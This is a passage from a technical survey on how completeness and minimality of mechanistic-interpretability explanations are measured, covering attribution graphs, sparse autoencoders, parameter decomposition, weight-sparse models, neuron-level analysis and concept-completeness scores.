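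*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) includes the unexplained remainder in its explanations. Its method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns a sparse dictionary like an SAE but predicts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature can contribute to the predicted output of the block in its own layer and in all later layers.

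The researchers replaced every feed-forward block of an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with 30 million features. Small errors in one layer can grow as they pass through the next.

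To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each block's output that the dictionary misses and hold the attention patterns fixed. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match however poor the dictionary is, so the match is not evidence of completeness. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation.

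Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the tokens of the prompt rather than from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- *Replacement* is the share of the paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

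For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the cross-layer transcoder and for a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because an error at any step excludes the whole path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, then 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence along a three-step path comes through features alone, and the share is smaller for longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. This may explain why their replacement scores differ so much when their completeness scores are nearly the same.

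The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left only 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

Error nodes matter most on unusual inputs, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. They could not trace what led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An average score over ordinary text would not reveal this problem.

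The scores also leave out anything the graph wasn't meant to explain. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" feeding directly into the prediction "Sally". The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the main step in the induction mechanism. A graph with no error nodes would still omit this step.

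An accurate transcoder may also use different mechanisms from the network. The researchers tested this by making the same changes to activations in the error-corrected model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

The SAE's reconstruction error can also affect experiments on single features. If a researcher edits a latent and replaces the original activation with the new reconstruction, this also removes the error, so the measured effect combines both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, which keeps the error in place.

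### Sufficiency and necessity of reconstructions

A reconstruction can be good enough for a task even if the error contains much of the same information. Makelov and colleagues therefore run two tests at chosen places in a network. For sufficiency, they replace the activation a with its reconstruction â and measure how well the network still does the task. For necessity, they keep only the error and hold the reconstruction at its average value:

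a → (average of â) + (a − â)

One test removes the dictionary's reconstruction from an activation, keeps only what the dictionary left out, and compares the resulting damage with that of mean-ablating the whole activation. If the two are equal, the network can do nothing useful with what the dictionary left out.

Suppose the intact network has a logit difference of 3.5 between the right and wrong answers, and mean ablation reduces it to 0.5. With the reconstruction alone, the difference is 3.2, so the dictionary preserves 91% of the original and looks nearly sufficient. With the error alone, it is 2.0, so removing the reconstruction does only 1.5 / 3.0 = 50% of the damage that removing everything does. The dictionary leaves out enough information for the network to do a good part of the task without the reconstruction, and the sufficiency test alone would not have shown this.

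Makelov and colleagues applied the tests to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. As a benchmark, they built dictionaries from the facts the task depends on, which are the two names and their order. These supervised dictionaries approximated the activations very well and let the researchers change the model's answers by editing a few features. SAEs also learned interpretable features for the task, but were less effective for controlling the model. The researchers could build the supervised benchmark only because they already knew what information the task requires.

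The sufficiency and necessity tests evaluate a dictionary as a whole, so a good result does not show that the individual features are right. Makelov and colleagues found a weakness they call feature occlusion in SAEs trained on the indirect-object prompts. When an activation contained two relevant properties, the SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They reproduced this in simple artificial data, which suggests it isn't specific to GPT-2.

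### Why perfect reconstruction does not fix the features

A dictionary with no reconstruction error can still misrepresent the features in an activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposing features partly cancel, which leaves an activation of (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned all three directions correctly assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

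Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of solution can minimise the reconstruction error in an idealised SAE, which has no bias terms and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. In their setting, the SAE is guaranteed to recover the true features only if they are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

The directions themselves can also be ambiguous. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show this for a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the SAE without a sparsity requirement. Let the columns of W be its directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The latents are z = Wᵀa and the reconstruction is WWᵀa. Now rotate the directions among themselves by replacing W with WQ, where Q is any rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity:

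(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction is the same for every activation, but the latents are now Qᵀz. If one latent used to indicate whether a text was French, a 45-degree rotation that mixes it with a second latent spreads that information equally over both. The latents together still contain the same information, but interpreting them one at a time gives a different account of the layer.

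Gupte and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Pythia-160M for five generations on text written by the previous generation, then adapted the original SAE to each new model. Adaptation largely restored reconstruction quality compared with a control model trained on real text. Classifiers that could use all the latents also did about as well as in the control, but classifiers limited to the one, two or five best latents did worse, so the information was still present but less concentrated in individual latents. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, they found no consistent loss of this kind after adaptation.

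Sparsity usually rules out such rotations, because spreading a feature over many latents makes more of them active. It doesn't always, as Delisle and Tan prove for activations that vary along a single direction v. Suppose an activation is s·v, with s positive. One latent pointing along v would rebuild it. So would two latents with the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

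where u is at right angles to v. If both have the activation s / (2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly s·v. This works for any angle θ below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. All of them are available to a TopK SAE that may use at least two latents, because it limits only how many are active.

Replacing u with another perpendicular direction gives a second dictionary that also reconstructs the activation perfectly. But the cosine similarity between any direction in the first pair and any in the second is cos² θ, which is only 0.03 at 80 degrees.

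Ablation can then make the latents look far more important than they are. At 80 degrees, removing both leaves a squared error of s², but removing only one leaves about 8.3s², because nothing cancels the remaining latent's u part. Niels and Iván's cancelling constants passed the minimality test for circuits for the same reason.

The dominant direction created by massive activations is close to this case. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by how much damage removing them caused. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a penalty on the size of the latents, which makes a single latent along v the solution with the lowest penalty, raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%, so neither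 measure would have revealed the difference. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share with a match rose only from 46% to 57%.

The three-unit network's activations are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so a dictionary with the single direction (1, 1, 1) reconstructs both perfectly. The table compares this dictionary with three others, each of which leaves the units it doesn't cover at their mean of ½.

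| Direction in the dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy with the reconstruction inserted |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0) | 67% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 33% | 100% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 33% | 50% |

Variance explained is lower for the second dictionary because it leaves out h3, which the network never uses. It is the same for the last two dictionaries, although one of them destroys the behaviour that the other preserves. Accuracy distinguishes those two but, as with mean ablation, does not detect the backup in h2.

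The first dictionary also passes both of Makelov and colleagues' tests. Its reconstruction is sufficient, and because it has no error, holding it at its average does the same damage as mean-ablating the layer. But the dictionary's only latent changes all three units together, so no experiment on that latent can reveal that h3 is unused. To find out, a researcher has to ablate h3 itself or look at the weights that lead to the output.

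## Sparsity and description length as measures of minimality

Reconstruction scores measure what a dictionary leaves out, but they put no limit on what it contains. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the training data would rebuild all of them perfectly and explain nothing. To claim that a dictionary is also minimal, researchers have to keep some quantity small, and they have at least four to choose from:

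- the number of features active on each input, often written L0
- the number of entries in the dictionary
- the number of connections between parts
- the length of the whole description, in bits

Reducing one of these can increase another.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Suppose a layer processes texts in 20 languages on 50 topics, and represents each text by adding a direction for its language to a direction for its topic. A dictionary with 70 entries, one per language and one per topic, reconstructs each activation with two active latents. A dictionary with 1,000 entries, one for each combination such as "French recipes", needs only one. The second dictionary is sparser but larger, so each is minimal in one sense.

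The usual SAE penalty on the total strength of the latents favours the larger dictionary. If all the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the small dictionary activates two latents at strength 1 for a French recipe, for a total of 2. The large dictionary activates one latent at a strength of about 1.41, because the combined direction for French recipes has length √2 before it is rescaled to length 1. Given enough entries, training can therefore replace "French" with fifty narrower latents, none of which means just "French". Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

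*Feature absorption* can happen without changing the dictionary's size. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of a "starts with S" direction and a direction specific to that word. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "short". Training can reduce this to one active latent by pointing the "short" latent along the sum of both directions and switching off the "starts with S" latent for that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" latent now detects words that start with S, except "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found this pattern in SAEs for language models.

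Absorption is a problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to respond to threats could fail to activate on the most common kind of threat because a narrower latent activates instead, and someone who looked only at the examples that activate the first latent would not notice the gap.

### Counting the bits

The *minimum description length* principle combines the competing quantities into one. It selects the explanation that allows someone to write down the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. For a dictionary, the total is

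bits for the directions + bits for the active latents on each input + bits for the reconstruction error

Naming one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. In the language example, the small dictionary needs log₂ 20 + log₂ 50 ≈ 4.3 + 5.6 bits to name the active latents for a text, and the large one needs log₂ 1,000. These are the same number, about 10 bits. Suppose each direction consists of 1,000 numbers at 8 bits each, every latent is simply on or off, and there are a million texts:

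| Bits needed | 70 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 0.56 million | 8 million |
| Active latents | 10 million | 10 million |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 10.5 million | about 18 million |

The small dictionary gives the shorter description, although it has twice as many active latents per text. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing SAEs by description length in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024).

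The result can change with the amount of data. Suppose the latents also vary in strength, each strength takes 4 bits to record, and the language and topic directions always have the same strength as each other. The large dictionary then saves 4 bits per text by recording one strength instead of two. After about 1.9 million texts, these savings exceed the bits needed to store its 930 extra directions, and the large dictionary gives the shorter description.

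Description length doesn't rule out absorption either. If a latent is active on a share p of inputs, recording whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per input. Suppose that 10% of words start with S and 1% are "short". Coding the two latents separately costs H(0.10) + H(0.01) = 0.550 bits per word in the obvious dictionary. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent is active on only 9% of words, and the cost falls to 0.517 bits. An ideal code would exploit the fact that "short" always starts with S, and would then need 0.516 bits for either dictionary. The shorter code therefore favours absorption or makes no difference. Absorption lengthens only the description in words, because "starts with S, except 'short'" is longer than "starts with S".

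### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal explanations of neural networks, applies similar reasoning to behaviour. Its *surprise accounting* adds the length of an explanation, in bits, to the surprise that remains given the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits.

For example, suppose a network reads 20 input bits and outputs 1 on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Inside it, h1 copies the seventh input bit, h2 inverts that bit, and the output is 1 if h1 or h2 is 1. Someone who knows none of this might expect each output to be random, which gives 1 bit of surprise per input.

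| Explanation | Cost in bits | Remaining surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| The output is "h1 or h2", not "h1 and h2" | 1 | about 435,000 |
| Also, h2 is the opposite of h1 | about 6.3 | 0 |

Given only the first fact, we would treat h1 and h2 as independent fair coin tosses and expect an output of 1 three-quarters of the time. Each correct prediction would then still carry log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. Specifying that h2 reads the same input bit as h1 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and specifying that it inverts that input takes one more bit. A true but irrelevant fact about another unit would lengthen the description without reducing the surprise.

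The total therefore penalises both missing and superfluous facts. No test in the earlier sections does this with a single number. But the total depends on how many bits the researcher assigns to each fact, and the method requires a behaviour that covers many inputs. The three-unit network from the first section has only two possible inputs, so writing down its outputs takes 2 bits and hardly any explanation could be shorter.

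### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights, which contain its calculation, whereas a dictionary describes its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this method, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) followed. On toy models with known mechanisms, these methods could recover mechanisms that spanned several neurons or shared dimensions.

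The latest version, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a *subcomponent* that reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training then minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

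1. **Random ablation.** Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. **Adversarial ablation.** Do the same with numbers chosen to cause the most damage.
3. **Importance.** Add up gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens, where p is a positive constant, so that few subcomponents count as important on each token.
4. **Frequency.** Multiply each gᵖ by log₂ (1 + the subcomponent's total over the batch), which penalises subcomponents that matter often.
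5. **Remainder.** Keep Δ small.

The frequency loss favors splitting a subcomponent that does unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on a different set of 1,000 tokens, with an importance of 1 on each of those tokens. The importance loss is 2,000 whether or not training splits the subcomponent in two. The frequency loss is 2,000 × log₂ 2,001 ≈ 21,900 for the single subcomponent but 2 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 19,900 for the pair.

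This pressure could in principle lead to endless splitting, but the ablation losses discourage it. Suppose training replaced one mechanism for French with fifty copies for different topics, each strong enough to do the job alone, and marked only the "recipes" copy as important on a recipe. The ablation test may switch the other 49 copies on or off in any combination, and with many of them on, the output would be far too large.

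The test can also remove one part of a cancelling pair without the other, so the method would count both of Niels and Iván's constants as important. The stricter definitions of a minimal circuit, however, exclude them.

In the three-unit network, the weights into h1, h2 and h3 are (1, 1, 1) and the weights to the output are (1, 1, 0). A separate subcomponent could represent each set. The second would show that h3 does not affect the output, which the dictionary direction (1, 1, 1) cannot show. When x is 1, the sum is 2 but only needs to reach 1, so either subcomponent could be halved while the other stayed intact. The importance values would not show that this slack comes from two separate units, h1 and h2, that back each other up.

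Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 were important on each token. The decomposition preserved the model's performance to very different degrees depending on how they ablated the rest:

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
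|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents at random strengths from g to 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each subcomponent at strength g | 2.99 | 9% |

The few hundred important subcomponents alone therefore reproduce a much less capable model. Adversarial ablation is also still a problem. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablation strengths, the KL divergence between the output and the original model's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust at that level, although they don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable.

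The evidence against splitting is stronger. The researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them at least once per million tokens. By contrast, the number of latents that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Transcoders also lost more performance at a given sparsity under the standard training objectives, but this difference disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives.

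The method supports the claim that few parts matter per token, but not that its whole description is short. One subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 10,000 in use contain between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they describe contain about 28 million. The reader benefits mainly because any one token involves about 2% of these subcomponents.

Parameter decomposition also changes which parts belong in a minimal list. In this model, one attention head seemed responsible for attending to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of that behaviour to one pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. A list of indispensable heads would have split this single mechanism into several entries.

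### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then pruned each model separately for each of 20 simple tasks, removing as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

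At equal performance on ordinary text, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one. The smallest ones are easy to follow. To close a string with the right quotation mark, one model uses 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head finds the mark using the first neuron's signal, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

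The circuits were sufficient under mean ablation, and removing them from the full model severely damaged performance. The researchers also used an explanation to predict a failure. In one model, a circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did cause the unpruned model to close nested lists incorrectly, and they caused the same error in similarly capable dense models.

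These circuits are minimal in the number of connections they use for one task. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The corresponding parts for the bracket task have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Counting connections also leaves out part of the description length, because a description of a sparse network has to include the locations of its nonzero weights. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the locations take about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the bits for its value.

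Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with similar abilities, and the researchers struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed a "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. This evidence is preliminary and comes from two tasks.

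The weights in a small circuit aren't necessarily interpretable individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from feed-forward blocks and asked a language model to write a rule for when each one mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text. On one new sample of text, 35% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's weight-sparse model had a rule that passed. Only 15% passed reliably across ten samples, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training greatly increased the share of weights with a short description, but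 most nonzero weights still lack one.

A more serious objection is that pruning can assemble a circuit that the original model didn't contain. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main result on models trained on simple stories, then examined the circuits. About 10 nodes were enough to predict "he" or "she" after a name. But about 30 nodes were enough for a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The original model had no reason to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so the pruning must have built one from parts that do other things.

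Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with two names of opposite genders, where the correct pronoun matches the first name. A circuit could solve this task by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second method. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that failed on nearly all of these same-gender sentences. A circuit can therefore be small, readable and accurate on the task without being the one the network uses. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have produced circuits with about 100 nodes.

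### Neurons as the units

Parameter decomposition and sparse training both assume that the parts of an ordinary network are poor units of explanation. Anthropic (2023) stated this assumption when it introduced its dictionaries, arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

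Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, a and b, with activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions are at right angles. For the same reason, evidence against superposition wouldn't show that neurons are the right units.

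Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are good units after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron counts twice. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

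Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and explains how the number depends on the activation threshold. Including weaker activations adds related subjects. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In small samples limited to strong activations, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. Deciding what counts as "one thing" also requires judgement.

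Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the loss by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

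Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, classified neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output.

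The three results support one another less than they seem to, because each counts something different. For example, a neuron could contribute a single concept in each sampled case but different concepts in different cases, and so still have several functions.

The main objection is about how many neurons a model needs at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As models grew, the share usually fell but the number rose:

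| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total. Just recording which neurons these are would take about a million bits per token by the formula for H(p), if the code treated each neuron separately.

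The post also corrects the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact another expert, which processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

Some of the apparent order may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unknown whether this holds for the model Tigges and colleagues studied. The answer could change how far the result generalises, as could the answer to testingthewaters' question about the choice of texts.

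Neurons have a clear advantage in description length, because the network already defines them, so nobody has to learn or write down a dictionary. If Cammarata's estimate holds up, most of them also have short descriptions. But the evidence doesn't show that a model uses few neurons on each token, or that a fact depends on only a few. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. Neurons also aren't necessarily the best detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to identify harmful text, and the neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

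## Rebuilding and retraining a network from the features found

If an explanation of a behaviour is complete, someone should be able to rebuild the behaviour from it. Researchers have tried this in four ways:

1. Write the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation.
2. Train a new predictor that sees only the features found.
3. Remove the inputs that supposedly matter and train the network again without them.
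4. Train a decoder to turn the explanation back into the network's activations.

A handwritten network contains only what its author put there. The other three tests involve training, which can make up for what the explanation lacks.

### Writing the weights by hand

InceptionV1 is an image classifier whose early layers contain *curve detectors*, neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explained how the network builds these detectors out of simpler ones for lines and edges. They then used the explanation to build their own curve detectors. A small program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, using values that one researcher chose without looking at the original network.

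Synthetic curves are easy to generate, as the companion article *Curve Detectors* points out. When both sets of neurons were tested on such curves, the handwritten neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The account of how lines combine into curves was therefore precise enough to produce working detectors without training.

However, the handwritten detectors did not cope with changes in colour and texture. The explanation was close to complete for plain drawn curves but not for photographs, and a comparison that varies only radius and orientation can't reveal this. The explanation also left out some curve detectors, because a rebuild can only include the parts that its author knows about. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that were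 not apparent from single neurons.

A rebuilt network can also work perfectly and still differ from the original. Someone who noticed only h1 in the three-unit network could write a network with a single hidden unit that copies the input bit x to the output. It would be 100% accurate but would lack the backup that h2 provides. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron is stricter than comparing outputs, but it wouldn't reveal the missing backup either, because the single unit would match h1 exactly.

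### Training a predictor on the features

Few explanations are detailed enough for anyone to write out the weights, so researchers usually let training fill in the rest. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a completeness score. Their concepts are directions in the activation space of one layer. For each input x, the concept scores v(x) record how strongly the activations point along each direction, with weak matches set to zero. A small network g learns to turn these scores back into activations for the layer, and the rest of the original network, which stays fixed, turns those into an answer. The score is

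completeness = (A(concepts) − A(chance)) / (A(network) − A(chance))

where A is accuracy on the true labels and A(concepts) is the accuracy with the best possible g. In practice, g had one hidden layer of 500 units. If a network is 90% accurate, chance is 10% and the concepts allow 74%, the completeness score is 64/80, or 80%.

The score can be 0 even when a researcher has found all but one of the relevant concepts, so it doesn't measure the share found. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that reports whether an odd number of its random input bits are 1. A list of all the bits scores 1, but leaving out any one bit lowers the score to 0, because whether the total is odd or even still depends on the missing bit.

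For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, nobody needs to train g. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the best accuracy directly. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if not, and let a be the network's answer, also 1 or −1. If the aim is to predict a, the best accuracy is

½ + ½ [ P(c = 1) · |E(a | c = 1)| + P(c = −1) · |E(a | c = −1)| ]

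where P is a probability and E an average. Suppose half of the images contain stripes. The network answers "zebra" for 90% of these and for 30% of the others, so the averages are 0.8 and −0.4. The best accuracy is ½ + ½ (0.4 + 0.2) = 80%, which comes from guessing "zebra" exactly when there are stripes. With chance at 50% and a perfect score at 100%, completeness is 60%.

Recent versions of the score compare the concepts with the network's own outputs instead of the true labels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines *model completeness error* as the smallest average error any permitted prediction head could achieve in recovering the outputs from the concepts. It distinguishes this from *attribution completeness*, which requires the concepts' assigned contributions, plus a baseline, to add up to the output. Attribution completeness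 alone is easy to achieve, since a researcher could assign the entire difference from the baseline to one concept.

For language models, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses *recovery accuracy*, the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when a reconstruction from the concepts replaces the original activation. This is closer to loss recovered, because it doesn't require training a new part to interpret the reconstruction.

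A high score can also come from a newly trained part. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learned one dictionary for several image models and trained a new linear classifier on each model's representations. Predictions from ten shared concepts agreed with those from the full dictionary 62% to 88% of the time, and removing the ten reduced agreement to between 26% and 48%. The ten concepts therefore matter to the new classifiers, but the comparison is with the full dictionary, so it doesn't measure what the dictionary left out.

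### Information present and information used

The main objection to all these trained predictors is that they show what information the features contain, not whether the original network uses it. The zebra formula, for example, depends only on how often the concept and the answer occur together, so a concept that the network ignores gets a perfect score if it always coincides with the answer.

In the three-unit network, that concept is h3. A new readout trained on h3 alone reaches 100% accuracy because h3 equals x. Keeping the original output rule fixed, as Yeh and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this, because the map g can learn to copy h3 into the places of h1 and h2, and the original rule then gives the right answer.

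| Units kept | Others at their means, no training | New readout trained on the kept units |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | 100% |
| h3 | 50% | 100% |
| h1, h2 | 100% | 100% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The trained readout gives the same score for every set that contains at least one unit. A researcher looking for the smallest passing set could therefore choose h3 alone, even though it is the only unit that does nothing.

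Retraining can refute a claim of completeness much more convincingly than it can support one. If a flexible readout with plenty of training data can't recover the behaviour from the listed features, the list almost certainly lacks information that the network uses. Trained models can also contain features that a readout can decode but the network does not use.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes the same objection to the completeness score. The paper studies networks that predict from labelled concepts and an extra, unlabelled channel. If the concepts contain everything the task requires, the completeness score is high even for a network that predicts from the extra channel alone. The paper instead proposes measuring how much the network relies on that channel.

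Retraining also can't show whether researchers have found the right directions. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the units of an image network with a large set of labelled concepts, such as "dog" or "wood", and counted how many distinct concepts had a detector in the layer. When they rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, that number fell by 80%.

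In a related experiment, they froze the lower layers of a network that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original representation and to 51.7% with a randomly rotated one, in which each unit is a random mixture of the original units. The rotation preserves all the information, and the retrained layers can learn to undo it. The two representations were almost equally good by this test, although far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept that people could name.

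### The capacity of the retrained part

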